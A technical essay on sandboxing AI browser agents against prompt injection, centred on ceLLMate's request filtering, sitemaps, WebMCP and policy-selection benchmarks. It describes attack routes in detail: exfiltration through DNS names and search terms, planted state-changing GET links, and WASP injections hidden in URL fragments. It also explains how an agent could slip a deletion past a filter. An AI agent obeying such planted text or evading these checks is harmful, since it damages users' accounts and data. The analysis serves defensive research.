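An allowed service can also extend the agent's reach beyond the list. In *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach*, on GitLab's blog, Abeles warns that a program can reach whatever is accessible from any allowed destination it can take over. A browser agent may need only an ordinary feature of an allowed site. For example, a translation site that fetches any address a visitor enters could show the agent a page from a blocked site, and the browser would send requests only to the translation site.

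Data can leave by similar routes. Trail of Bits had an agent put a stolen word in front of an allowed domain, as in `leaked-data.wikipedia.org`. The site doesn't exist, but the computer has to look up the name to find that out, and anyone who can observe unencrypted lookups can read the word. In another test, the agent added the stolen data to an unusual Google search, and the attacker could look for those terms in the reports Google gives website owners. Chrome's restriction to known addresses should stop the first method, but it may not stop the second, which uses a search engine for its normal purpose.

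Some products for coding agents already filter on more than domain names. NVIDIA (2026) says its OpenShell sandbox can decrypt traffic and apply separate rules to different paths on the same server. It can also tie each permitted destination to particular programs, so the agent can't reach an approved server through an unapproved program. With path rules, an administrator could let an agent read a project's issues without giving it access to the rest of the server, but somebody would first have to find out which paths the issues use.

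## What HTTP requests do and do not reveal about an agent's actions

A rule about paths helps only if the path shows what a request does, and checking requests works only if every change to a user's account travels in a request the sandbox can stop. Meng and colleagues write in their abstract that every interface action with a side effect leads to "network communication" with the website's server, but their sandbox checks only HTTP requests. Some websites also send changes in other ways, and some send HTTP requests that are hard to interpret.

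### One deletion in three forms

Suppose an agent clicks "Delete" on document 42. Depending on how the developers built the site, the page might send any of these:

```
REST
  DELETE /api/documents/42

GraphQL
  POST /graphql
  { "operationName": "RemoveDoc",
    "query": "mutation RemoveDoc { deleteDocument(id: 42) { ok } }" }

WebSocket (on a connection that is already open)
  { "seq": 318, "ops": [ { "t": 7, "doc": 42 } ] }
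```

REST is a style of web design in which each thing has its own address and the HTTP method specifies what to do with it. A filter can recognise this deletion from the method and the address, which is also how ceLLMate recognises an Amazon order. Real sites often don't follow this pattern. An HTML form can send only GET or POST, so in Ruby on Rails, the framework behind GitLab, a form requests a deletion by sending a POST with a hidden field, `_method=delete`. The filter then has to read the body to tell a deletion from an update to the same address.

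GraphQL is a query language for web services, and a site that uses it typically sends all its calls to one address. To recognise a request that deletes a document, a filter has to decode the body, parse the query and find the field `deleteDocument`. The operation name is easier to find, but it is only a label that the page's programmers chose. Some sites send a short hash in place of the query, so the filter needs a table of hashes, which may change whenever the developers release a new version. Others put several operations into one request, so the sandbox can't block a forbidden operation without blocking the rest.

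Meng and colleagues' design could handle the simpler GraphQL cases, although they never mention GraphQL, because a sitemap entry can specify what a request's body must contain. According to Google, an extension can get a request's body from Chrome as decoded form fields or raw bytes. The rule-only extensions that Google lets home users install can't read the body, so they would have to allow or block everything sent to `/graphql`. Blocking it all would probably make the site unusable.

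GraphQL is one example of a remote procedure call, in which the page asks the server to run a named function. Another, gRPC-Web, names the function in the URL but encodes its arguments in a binary body. A filter could block all deletions on such a site without reading the body, but it would need the site's message definitions to allow the deletion of document 42 and no other.

It is unclear how much of the web each form covers, and the ceLLMate paper gives no figures. Meng and colleagues estimate the size of a full GitLab sitemap from the roughly 190 REST functions that GitLab documents. But GitLab's pages also use GraphQL for some tasks. The requests a page sends can also differ from those a company documents for outside programmers, so whoever writes the sitemap has to check what the pages actually send.

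### Why WebSocket messages are hard to police

A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that the page and the server can send each other messages at any time. It begins with an HTTP request, called the handshake, which asks the server to switch to the WebSocket protocol. The browser attaches the user's cookies to the handshake. The server typically treats every later message on the connection as coming from that user, so one HTTP request can authorize thousands of actions.

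Chrome's extension interface originally did not expose even the WebSocket handshake. Chromium's *Support WebSocket in WebRequest API*, a change to the browser's source code, exposed the handshake but not the messages that follow. A 2017 Adblock Plus ticket shows that the ad blocker had relied on workarounds, including a wrapper around the page's WebSocket function, until Chrome 58 made them unnecessary. In Mozilla's *Support intercepting WebSocket connections from WebExtensions*, a Firefox developer asked whether the newer extension interface would let him rebuild a tool for monitoring WebSocket messages.

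Meng and colleagues explain why reading the messages would not be enough to enforce a rule. Many sites use their own formats, often binary ones. In the example above, nothing in the message shows that `"t": 7` means "delete". A single message may also contain several changes, and a collaborative editor usually sends each change as a small difference from the previous version of the document.

When an editor sends only the changes to a document, each change has little meaning on its own. "Remove 4 characters at position 210" might correct a typo or take the word "not " out of a contract. To tell which, a filter would need its own up-to-date copy of the document. It also couldn't safely drop one message and pass the rest, because the positions in later messages depend on the earlier change. The page and the server would end up with different versions of the text, and the editor might report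 an error or save the wrong thing.

A sandbox can still refuse the handshake. Chrome's simpler rule system also supports this, since the source file from Chromium (2017) lists `websocket` as a request type that a rule can match. Refusing the handshake could suit a read-only task if the page loads its content through ordinary requests. But many sites use the same connection to receive updates and send changes, so blocking it may leave a chat window empty or put an editor into offline mode.

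### Google Docs and Figma

In the first version of their paper, Meng and colleagues wrote that some sites, such as Google Docs and Figma, send messages only over WebSockets. If so, a request filter could not control edits in two popular office tools.

The claim looks wrong for Google Docs, where edits have generally shown up in the browser's network panel as POST requests to an address ending in `/save`. It fits Figma better, because Figma's engineers have described using WebSockets for live editing. Even in Figma, ordinary HTTP requests probably handle much of what happens outside the drawing, such as sharing a file.

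This correction only partly helps ceLLMate, because the body of a Google Docs save contains coded insertions and deletions, much like the ones an editor might send over a WebSocket. A sandbox could make the document read-only by blocking every save, and it could block the separate request that moves a whole document to the bin. But letting an agent fix spelling while stopping it from rewriting a paragraph would require the same knowledge of the document whether the edits travel over HTTP or a WebSocket. Whether a rule can tell such edits apart depends on how the site encodes them, and HTTP doesn't guarantee a readable encoding.

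### Other channels out of the browser

WebTransport is a newer alternative to WebSockets. Chrome extensions have been able to see its handshake since version 96, but Google says they cannot observe or intervene in the session once it is open. WebRTC, which websites use for video calls, can also carry data directly between two browsers without using HTTP, although the browsers usually find each other through messages to the site's server.

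A service worker is a script that a website installs in the browser to run in the background, often so that the site works offline. Its ordinary HTTP requests don't belong to any tab, so a sandbox that limits a single tab could miss them. This is one reason to give the agent a whole browser session, as ceLLMate does. A service worker can also save a request while the connection is down and send it later. If the sandbox lifts its rules when the task ends, a saved request that the rules forbid could then go out.

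The entries for extensions on WebSockets and WebTransport come from Google's documentation, and the others follow from how each method generally works.

| Channel | Browser extension | Chrome DevTools Protocol | Decrypting proxy | Patched page functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSocket messages | Handshake only | Can read messages but not stop them | Can read and stop them | Can read and stop them, unless the site undoes the patch |
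| WebTransport messages | Handshake only | Handshake only | Usually nothing | Can read and stop them, unless the site undoes the patch |
| WebRTC data | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing readable | Can read and stop it, unless the site undoes the patch |
| Service worker requests | Yes, without a tab | Yes, if the tool also connects to the worker | Yes | No |

A modified browser could cover every row, but it would still have to interpret what it found.

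These gaps are smaller than the table suggests, because ceLLMate assumes the attacker can write text on a trusted site but can't run code there. The attacker can only get the agent to use features the site already has, so planted text can't make GitLab open a WebRTC connection if GitLab's developers never wrote one. Missing WebSocket messages hardly matters for a shop that uses them only to show delivery updates, but a rule against messaging strangers would have no effect on a chat service that sends every message over a WebSocket.

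### GET requests that change something

The HTTP standard calls GET a "safe" method, meaning that a client that sends one expects to read something without changing anything. Servers can ignore this convention. The standard requires site owners to refuse actions requested through addresses such as `page?do=delete` when they arrive by GET. In 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching links before anyone clicked them, and it deleted people's data on sites that used plain links for deletion.

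Links that log a user out, confirm an email address or unsubscribe from a mailing list often still work this way. The login link in the Trail of Bits attack, which signed the user in to the attacker's account, is a more harmful example.

State-changing GETs are especially useful to an attacker because most agents can open a URL directly. The attacker can write the complete request into a product review as a URL, and when the agent opens it, the browser adds the user's cookies. For a POST, the agent usually has to find the right form and submit it, which takes more steps and gives the model more chances to detect that something is wrong.

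A sandbox that allows every GET and checks only the other methods would miss these attacks. ceLLMate's design avoids this flaw because a sitemap can list GET requests, and Amazon's lists the one that opens the cart. But whoever writes the sitemap has to find the GETs that change something, which can be hard to spot among the hundreds that load pages, pictures and scripts.

### Details the request leaves out

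Some requests can't be understood without information stored on the server. An Amazon order request, for example, leaves out the price. A bank might split a transfer into two requests, the first containing the payee and amount and the second containing only a confirmation code. To limit the amount, the sandbox would have to check the first request or store it until the second arrives.

Requests are also a poor record of what an agent reads. A policy can block the request that opens the shopping cart, but if the shop also shows the cart's contents in a side panel, the agent can read them there. A webmail page may load the opening lines of fifty messages along with the inbox, so the browser sends no new request when the agent reads one of them.

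Chrome's memory cache creates a smaller gap. According to Google, this cache holds recently loaded items, and extensions never see requests that Chrome answers from it. If the sandbox starts to block a resource that a tab has already loaded, the page may still show it, even after a refresh. An extension can clear the cache up to 20 times in ten minutes. The gap does not affect deletions or purchases, because those requests have to reach the server.

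Some side effects never reach the server. A page can put text on the user's clipboard, including a harmful command that the user later pastes into a terminal. It can also create a file in the browser and save it to the computer without downloading anything from a server. These effects are mostly outside the account that ceLLMate tries to protect, but an attacker could still use them.

### Requests that nobody clicked for

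An open web page sends requests even when nobody touches it. It may check for new notifications, save a draft, renew the login, load advertisements and report to an analytics service. A filter that intercepts the page's requests can't easily distinguish these from the ones the agent's last click caused. If it blocks too many, the site may stop updating or log the user out.

ceLLMate avoids this by letting through unlisted requests to the approved site and requests to allowlisted servers. Neither exception depends on who caused the request, so a hijacked agent can use both.

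The allowlist is risky when it covers more than the site's own servers. Meng and colleagues' example for Amazon includes the pattern `*.amazon.dev`, which matches every host under that name. Amazon presumably controls all of those hosts. But many sites keep pictures and attachments with a commercial storage service, where any customer can create an address under the same domain. If a developer allowlists the whole domain so that pictures load, the agent can also reach whatever an attacker stores there. Listing exact hosts and paths avoids this, but pictures stop loading when their addresses change.

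Background requests can also carry out actions that a policy controls. Suppose a user lets an agent read a half-finished email but not change it. The webmail page may save the draft every few seconds, using the same request that it sends when someone edits the text. A rule that blocks edits would also block these automatic saves, and the page might then show repeated error messages that confuse the agent. A rule that counts actions may overcount, because a page may automatically resend a request after a slow reply.

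### Requests missing from the sitemap

ceLLMate's default depends on the site. Meng and colleagues write that it "falls back to the status quo" when a sitemap is incomplete or incorrect, which suggests that it allows unlisted requests on an approved site. They say it blocks access to sites that are neither approved nor on the allowlist.

"Status quo" accurately describes a missing entry, since the agent can then do what it could have done without ceLLMate. It describes an incorrect entry less accurately, because ceLLMate may block a harmless request that matches an overly broad pattern. A worse failure would occur if Amazon moved its order request to a new address and nobody updated the sitemap. The order would then be an unlisted request, and ceLLMate would let it through at any price, even though the user had approved a box showing a $50 limit.

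If ceLLMate blocked unlisted requests, as COBRA does, the stale price limit would fail safely because the agent couldn't order at all. But each new feature on the site could break the agent until somebody added the feature's requests to the sitemap.

A compromise would be to allow unlisted GETs and block other unlisted requests. The forms of request described above make this less attractive than it sounds:

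| Request missing from the sitemap | Allow unlisted requests | Block unlisted requests | Allow only unlisted GETs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a picture | Works | Picture missing | Works |
| Reading data through a GraphQL POST | Works | Page may be empty | Page may be empty |
| Sending analytics by POST | Works | Usually harmless, but may break the page | Usually harmless, but may break the page |
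| Deleting a document by POST | A hijacked agent can do it | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deleting a document by GET | A hijacked agent can do it | Blocked | A hijacked agent can do it |

The compromise would suit an older site that changes things only through forms. On a site built around GraphQL, the sitemap would need to list every query that reads data, which is nearly as much work as blocking everything by default.

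The choice could also depend on the site. For a bank, a failed task is usually better than an unexpected transfer, so blocking unlisted requests seems right. For a news site where the user could lose only a reading list, blocking them would cause more trouble than it prevents. The developers could first run the sandbox in a mode that records unlisted requests without blocking them, then use the record to fill gaps in the list. Browsers already offer such a mode for Content Security Policy, which lets a website limit what its own pages may load.

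### What the agent must not be able to do

Even a complete sitemap covers only what passes through web pages. Meng and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can't open local files, change browser settings or use developer tools, since each of these would give it a way around the sandbox.

An agent that can open local files can read a document full of passwords without sending anything over the network. It could then type the passwords into a site that the policy allows, and the resulting request would look normal. Uploads are also hard to check, because Google's interface gives an extension the file's name and path instead of its contents. A rule could allow only `receipt.pdf`, but it couldn't check what the file contained.

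The extension couldn't keep an agent out of the browser settings by checking addresses, because Chrome's settings pages use an internal `chrome://` address, which Google doesn't list among the types visible to extensions.

Developer tools let an agent run its own code in a page. Requests from this code to a website still go through the sandbox, so a rule based on the address or body can block them. But the code can alter a displayed price, and it can also send requests that the site's own pages never would. For example, it can give a GraphQL deletion a harmless operation name, and a filter that checks only the name would let it through.

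Some current products don't fit these assumptions. Claude for Chrome can insert scripts into pages, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner warned, and it is an extension. ceLLMate probably can't get permission to inspect requests that another extension starts, so it may not be able to inspect what such an agent sends from its own background code. An agent may also have a direct connection to the user's email or calendar through its vendor's servers, and requests over that connection never pass through the user's browser.

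The limit to one task at a time will matter to anyone who uses an agent in a running conversation, which is how vendors present agents. Suppose the user asks for a summary of some product reviews, then asks the agent to buy the best product, and then asks it to email the receipt to a colleague. If the sandbox adds permissions with each request and never removes any, the agent can eventually read reviews, place orders and send email. An instruction planted in a review is still in the model's context, and the agent could now follow it using permissions it did not have when it read the review.

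Removing old permissions after each user request would help, but a follow-up often depends on the earlier conversation. "Buy the best one" can't be understood without the agent's summary, which the planted text may have influenced. The model that selects the policies would have to read that summary to know what the user meant, but ceLLMate protects that model by showing it no web content. Meng and colleagues leave managing accumulated context and permissions to future work.

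## Who writes the rules, and whether a model can pick the right ones

ceLLMate can protect a user only if two things go right before the agent starts. Somebody has to write an accurate list of the website's actions, with policies to match, and a language model has to pick the policies that the user's task needs. Meng and colleagues tested the model's choices, but they wrote the policies for those tests themselves and name no website that publishes its own.

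### Why websites might cooperate

Meng and colleagues want each website's developers to write its sitemap and policies. The developers know which requests the site accepts, because they wrote the code that handles them. They also have a reason to protect their users, and a site that is safe for agents may attract more customers.

Developers already do similar work when they document their sites' functions for outside programmers and write security rules for their own pages. Many also publish a robots.txt file, which lists pages that search engines' crawlers should avoid. The closest precedent is OAuth scopes, the permissions a user grants to let one online service access their account on another. They show that large sites can divide an account's powers into parts with understandable names.

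But a company has to define scopes before other services can connect in this way. A browser agent can use any site that a person can, even without a sitemap, so the site's developers can put off writing one indefinitely.

The work looks manageable for a large company. The 51 entries Meng and colleagues wrote by hand for GitLab are equivalent to about a quarter of the functions GitLab documents. But GitLab is an unusually easy case, because it documents so much and publishes most of its source code.

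Keeping a sitemap correct is probably harder than writing it. If programmers change a request and forget the matching entry, the site and the agent both still work, so nobody has a reason to notice that a rule has stopped applying.

### The precedent of Content Security Policy

Meng and colleagues cite Content Security Policy as an example of the rules that developers already write. It is mainly meant to stop scripts that an attacker has planted from running. Like a sitemap, it is optional, protects the site's own users, and depends on developers describing their site correctly.

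Browsers have supported Content Security Policy (CSP) since the early 2010s, but the HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* found it on just under a fifth of websites in 2024. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google examined about 26,000 distinct policies from 1.7 million hosts. About 95% of the policies that tried to restrict scripts could not stop an attacker from running one.

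Two mistakes were especially common. Some developers permitted all scripts written directly into a page because their own pages relied on them, which also permitted an attacker's scripts. Others allowed an entire outside domain that hosted something an attacker could exploit, as 14 of the 15 most commonly allowed domains did. The same mistake is easy to make with ceLLMate's allowlist of outside servers.

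A ceLLMate sitemap is easier to get right than a Content Security Policy in one respect, because it needs to cover only the actions that matter for security. A Content Security Policy has to account for every script on a page, including those from advertisers, and a strict one can easily break the page, so developers loosen it. Leaving an action out of a sitemap breaks nothing, so developers don't face the same pressure to loosen the rules, but there is also no broken page to alert anyone to a mistake.

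The low adoption rate may also be less worrying than it looks, because it covers every kind of website, and most sites hold nothing that a hijacked agent could misuse. Users would get most of the benefit if the few hundred services where they keep their money, email and code published good sitemaps. Those services also tend to have security teams, but the record of Content Security Policy suggests that many of their sitemaps would have serious gaps.

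### Administrators, volunteers and generators

A company's administrators could write the lists, since they have authority over their employees' browsers and need to cover only the sites their staff use. ceLLMate's design allows for this, and Meng and colleagues advise anyone who writes custom policies to be conservative. But they also argue that the meaning of a site's requests is opaque to people outside its development team. Their work on GitLab and Amazon shows that outsiders can work out what some requests do. An administrator could do the same for a well-documented service, but would have trouble proving that the list was complete.

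Volunteers could share the work of writing rules, as they do for ad blocking. Many ad blockers rely on EasyList, a public list of rules for recognising advertisements. Nobody needs the advertisers' permission to add a rule, and the list works on a huge number of sites.

An outdated rule can do more harm in ceLLMate than in an ad blocker. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2020) found that EasyList had grown to more than 60,000 rules and that about 90% of its blocking rules did nothing in ordinary browsing. Those unused rules do an ad blocker little harm, but if a sitemap entry is out of date, ceLLMate may no longer control the action it was meant to cover.

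Volunteers would also find gaps more slowly than they do for ad blockers. Anyone can see a missed advertisement, but a missing entry for bank transfers shows up only when somebody with an account at the bank makes a transfer and examines the traffic. A malicious volunteer could give a dangerous request a harmless name, so somebody would have to review each contribution.

Software could help most with keeping sitemaps up to date. Many web frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build sites, keep a table that connects each address to the function that handles it. FastAPI can generate a site's documentation from its code, and Meng and colleagues propose similar sitemap generators for other popular frameworks, such as Django and Flask. If developers ran one with every release, it would update the sitemap automatically when an address changed.

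A generator of this kind could list every request a site accepts, but a person would still have to decide which ones are dangerous and how to group them into policies. The server's code also may not show where the total appears on a checkout page. The tool that Zingrillo and colleagues built to draft sitemaps missed some operations, so a person should also check the result.

### Giving agents named tools instead

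Meng and colleagues doubted that websites would soon offer agents named functions through the Model Context Protocol, but a related proposal, WebMCP, has since spread faster than their doubts would suggest.

Google Chrome (2026) describes WebMCP as a proposed web standard that lets a page offer structured tools to agents. The page registers a function with the browser, along with its name, description and accepted inputs. An agent can then call a function such as `checkout` instead of looking for the right button. The function runs inside the open page and uses the user's existing login. With ordinary MCP, the agent instead connects to a separate server and needs no open page.

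Chrome began a public trial of WebMCP with version 149 in June. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* estimates that the trial will run through version 156 and that the finished feature will arrive in version 157. Edge has its own trial, which was due to end on 17 November according to Microsoft's *WebMCP*.

Several large companies adopted WebMCP in August, Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, put ten tools on every storefront built with its Liquid template system. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, released a preview that lets site owners add tools without changing their site's code. OpenAI added support to the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app. The company materials that Search Engine Journal reviewed gave no figures for how often agents use these tools or the tools fail.

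WebMCP is still a draft from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), and it is not on the W3C's formal standards track. According to Search Engine Journal, Mozilla is neutral on it, and the team behind WebKit, Safari's engine, opposes it. The unofficial guide *WebMCP*, whose status table dates from November, lists both positions as still under discussion. The interface also keeps changing. Nabors (2026), in *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents*, notes that the draft's editors removed two functions in March, replaced another a few weeks later, and then moved the whole interface to a different part of the browser's programming environment. Each change could mean more work for sites that had already adopted WebMCP.

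These events are partly encouraging for sitemaps. Shopify did not have to persuade each shop's owner to write tools, because it controls the software they share. It could presumably publish one sitemap for its standard checkout and cover all those shops at once. But it has less commercial incentive to do so, because a sitemap only prevents harm, while a tool that helps an agent fill a cart may bring in sales.

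WebMCP also does not limit what an agent can do. If a page offers no suitable tool, ChatGPT can go back to clicking and typing, so a rule that covers only the tools would leave every button on the page available. One of Shopify's tools takes the user to the checkout without completing the purchase, but the checkout page still has an order button that a hijacked agent could click. Only a browser that barred the agent from clicking, or a check on requests, would prevent that.

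### Chrome's security advice for WebMCP

Google does not present WebMCP as a defence against prompt injection. Google developer Andre Cipriani Bandarra leaves that defence to the agent, according to The Decoder's *Google's WebMCP moves the web closer to becoming a structured database*.

Google Chrome's guidance for agent developers (2026) describes two ways to attack an agent through these tools. A malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name, description or inputs. An honest site's tool can return text that a stranger wrote, such as a comment with planted instructions. The guidance recommends limiting the agent to sites that the task needs, asking the user to confirm actions, and assuming that every tool can change something unless the site clearly marks it as read-only. It also recommends spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues defeated with attacks adapted to it.

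Google Chrome (2026) separately advises websites to label their tools. One label marks tools that are read-only, another marks tools that may return untrusted text, and a third marks tools that take serious actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first.

These labels have the same weakness as a sitemap, because the website writes them and nothing guarantees they are true. A malicious site could mark a tool as read-only and have it collect whatever data the agent passes to it. The developers of an honest site could forget to mark a transfer as serious.

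### When a site's interests differ from the user's

Meng and colleagues trust a site's developers to write honest rules. Participants questioned a similar assumption in a November 2025 discussion, recorded in the draft minutes of W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025). One said a publisher that dislikes automated visitors would want to mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. Another suggested a shop could label the real price as unsafe for agents and give them a "safe" button with a higher price. The participants were not speaking for the W3C.

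ceLLMate's sitemaps could have similar problems. A subscription service could list "cancel subscription" in its sitemap and publish no policy that allows it. ceLLMate would then stop every agent from cancelling, and the user would see this as a security measure. An administrator or an expert user could write the missing policy, but most people could not.

Users can lose money or time to this kind of abuse, but it doesn't help a stranger who has planted text on the site. A site that refuses too much also doesn't weaken its users' protection against injection. Browser makers could reduce the problem by letting the user, but not the agent, override a site's refusal.

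### A test of choosing the right policies

Meng and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well three language models choose among a site's policies.

The starting point for the benchmark was WebBench, a collection of web tasks from the companies Halluminate and Skyvern. WebBench has many tasks that change something in a user's account, which are the ones a sandbox needs to control, while other collections mostly have tasks that look something up without logging in. The final benchmark has 209 tasks: 149 for shops, 36 for travel sites and 24 for code-hosting sites such as GitHub.

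The team first rewrote the tasks, because many were too vague to be realistic requests. One original task asked the agent to put a striped top in the cart on the clothing site Shein and note the price. The new version gives a brand and size, and allows the agent to check out only if the total is under $50. The team also wrote policies for the websites. Two researchers separately marked the smallest set of policies each task needs, then compared their answers.

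Each model received a task and descriptions of the site's policies. Its choice counted as correct only if it matched the researchers' set exactly. For some shopping and travel tasks, the model also had to fill in values, such as a spending limit. The table shows how many tasks each model got right before and after the team added notes about the type of site.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
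|---|---|---|---|
| Shops, of 149 | 144 | 145 | 148 |
| Travel, of 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| Code hosting, of 24 | 23 | 24 | 23 |
| All tasks, of 209 | 201 | 204 | 207 |
| All tasks with notes, of 209 | 207 | 206 | 208 |
| Values for shops, of 32 | 27 | 26 | 31 |
| Values for shops with notes, of 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Values for travel, of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without the notes, the models made 8, 5 and 2 mistakes respectively across the 209 tasks. Newer models have since replaced all three and would probably do at least as well. The results suggest that a model can pick the right policies when they are well described and the request is clear.

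The benchmark made both conditions easier to meet than they would be in practice. When the two researchers disagreed about a task, they sometimes reworded the task or the policy descriptions. This is a reasonable way to get reliable answers, but it removes ambiguity that would make the task harder for a model. Developers of real websites would write their descriptions without checking them against each user's request.

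The benefit of the notes, which explain such things as how a wishlist differs from a shopping cart, is also uncertain. The team wrote them after studying the models' mistakes and then tested them on the same tasks, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

The code-hosting group is the smallest, although a mistake there could let an agent delete somebody's work. Gemini got 24 out of 24 tasks right, but its true error rate could still be one in ten, since a model that unreliable would get a perfect score about 8% of the time.

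The team tested values that were numbers, yes-or-no settings or choices from fixed lists. It left out free text because a model can express the same meaning in many ways, and a simple comparison would mark some correct answers wrong. The test therefore doesn't show how reliably a model would fill in an email recipient or a delivery address, which an attacker would often want to change.

### Choosing the websites

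Before a model can choose policies, it has to work out which websites the task needs. Meng and colleagues tested this step separately. They removed the website's name from some tasks, so that the right answer was "none", and combined single-site tasks into tasks that needed two or three sites.

| Websites in the task | Tasks | GPT-5.1 correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro correct | Claude Opus 4.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
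| None | 136 | 135 | 131 | 132 |
| One | 205 | 191 | 205 | 205 |
| Two | 205 | 205 | 205 | 203 |
| Three | 205 | 205 | 205 | 204 |

When the task named no website, the models sometimes guessed one from a brand. One model chose sony.com for a request for a Sony product, though the user could have meant any shop that sells it. In most of its 14 mistakes on single-site tasks, GPT-5.1 instead left out a site that was needed. For example, it failed to return kohls.com for a task that clearly required the website of the retailer Kohl's, but it didn't make this mistake when the same kind of task was part of a longer one.

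A request succeeds only if both choices are right. If mistakes in the two steps are independent, GPT-5.1 would get both right on about 90% of single-site tasks without the notes:

191/205 × 201/209 ≈ 0.90

For Gemini the figure is about 98%, and for Claude about 99%. The user could still correct a wrong policy in the approval box.

ceLLMate rejects requests that don't make the website clear, so its accuracy in choosing policies applies only to the requests it accepts. Many people type requests like "get me a new kettle" because they expect the agent to work out the details. ceLLMate could ask which shop they want, but each extra question makes the agent less convenient than one with no sandbox.

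### How the models go wrong

Meng and colleagues sort the mistakes in choosing policies into three types.

The first error is confusing two similar things on a website. In one case, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. The task mentioned a maximum price, and the model chose a policy with a price condition even though that policy applied to the wrong list.

A model can also grant too much access. For example, someone creating a GitHub repository can add a starter file and choose who may see the repository. If the description of the policy for creating repositories doesn't make clear that it covers these options, the model may add other policies to cover them.

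A model can also grant too few permissions, often because it focuses on the most prominent part of a request. If the user asks the agent to look at an Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50, the agent needs permission both to view the cart and to place the order. If the model grants only permission to order, the agent can't open the cart.

The missing values came from a similar problem. One task was to add a hair dryer to a cart and then change the quantity to three. Each step needed a quantity, but the models often left out the first because "a hair dryer" only implies it. Instructions to fill in implied values, along with the other notes, fixed all these errors in the shopping tasks.

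When a model grants too few permissions, the agent usually gets stuck, so the user can see the problem, add the missing permission and try again. An extra permission causes no trouble until an attacker plants text that exploits it, so the user may never find out about it. A model that occasionally grants too little is therefore safer than one that grants too much just as often.

A selector still shouldn't always choose the smaller set when in doubt, because people whose tasks keep failing may approve everything or turn the sandbox off. The best balance depends on the action. An unnecessary permission to view a wishlist does little harm, but one to delete a repository could be disastrous. Meng and colleagues' accuracy score treats these two mistakes as equal.

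### Choosing from a list or writing new rules

Progent, the system that restricts which functions an agent may call, is more flexible. It has its own language for writing rules, and either a person or a language model can write them for each task. For example, a model could write a rule that lets an agent send email only to one named colleague.

Meng and colleagues chose a fixed list of policies because it gives the model fewer ways to be wrong. Developers can test a ready-made policy before anyone uses it, whereas a newly written rule can contain an error nobody has seen. Researchers can also evaluate the model's choice more easily, by comparing it with a known answer. And if a site's developers never publish a policy that allows account deletion, the model can't grant that permission by mistake.

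Users who choose from a list of policies can set only the limits that the developers anticipated. If no policy refers to the cart's total, for example, they can't set a $50 limit. Writing a new rule could make that possible, but only if the sitemap specified where to find the total.

The argument for a fixed list is convincing for actions that could do serious damage, but Meng and colleagues did not test it by comparing the two methods on the same tasks. The methods could also work together, with a site's policies setting the outer limit and a model only adding restrictions within it. An error in the model's rules might then block something useful, but it could not let the agent do anything the site's policies forbid.

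### What the user's approval adds

ceLLMate shows its approval box at a good time, before any web page can influence the agent. One participant in the W3C discussion suggested the same approach, in which the user grants access at the start of a task and the agent stays logged out of everything else.

People may not read the box, however. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the lists of permissions that Android then showed users before they installed an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. A box that appears before every task could become just as easy to ignore.

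People do respond to some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that Chrome users continued past about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, but past 70% of warnings about a site's encryption. ceLLMate's box is a harder case than a malware warning because it appears when nothing is wrong, and the user has to notice one unnecessary permission in a list of reasonable ones.

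The box probably helps users most when a value is wrong. A user who asked for a coffee maker under $50 can easily see that the limit is set to 500, but may not know whether buying it requires permission to update the cart. Meng and colleagues did not test how many wrong choices users catch, so their accuracy figures don't show how much safety the box adds.

A model could instead learn what each person tends to approve. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on people's decisions about which data an agent could use. It predicted their later decisions with about 85% accuracy, rising to about 94% when it was confident. This could reduce the number of permission requests, but one wrong answer in seven is too many for actions such as bank transfers. The model also predicts what a person would allow, which may be more than the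 task needs.

Asking the user again before a serious action could catch a permission that should not have been granted at the start. ChatGPT's browser does this for purchases, deletions, account changes and messages, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser*. ceLLMate could do it more reliably than an agent that has to recognise such actions on the screen, because the sitemap identifies the request. The browser would have to show the question outside the web page because, as another participant in the W3C discussion pointed out, an agent can click "yes" itself when a website asks for confirmation.

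## What the tests measured: blocked attacks and added delay

Choosing the right policies protects a user only if the browser enforces them. The first version of the ceLLMate paper did not test any attacks. Meng and colleagues argued that their test of policy selection was enough, because ceLLMate decides every request by fixed rules, so anyone who knows the policy can work out which attacks it would stop. They said the share of attacks that got through would depend on how finely the site's policies divide its actions and how well the model chooses among those policies.

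This argument assumes that the sitemap lists every dangerous request and that the extension works as designed, and neither is certain. The revised paper adds an attack test on GitLab, and both versions report how much ceLLMate slows GitLab's pages.

### Why WASP's attacks were too weak

The attacks come from *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs on working copies of GitLab and a forum similar to Reddit. The attacker can write only what an ordinary user of these sites could, such as an issue, a post or a comment. The attacker has 21 goals, 12 on GitLab and nine on the forum. The GitLab goals include deleting the user's project, making the attacker one of its owners, and adding a key that gives write access to the code.

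The team paired each goal with two simple user tasks, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, and wrote each attack in two versions, for 84 cases in total. The plain version is a claim that the agent must first visit a certain address and follow an instruction there to complete the user's task. The other version puts the instruction in a link, after a # sign. The server ignores that part of the address, but an agent that can see the current address still reads the instruction, even if the previous page is no longer in its memory.

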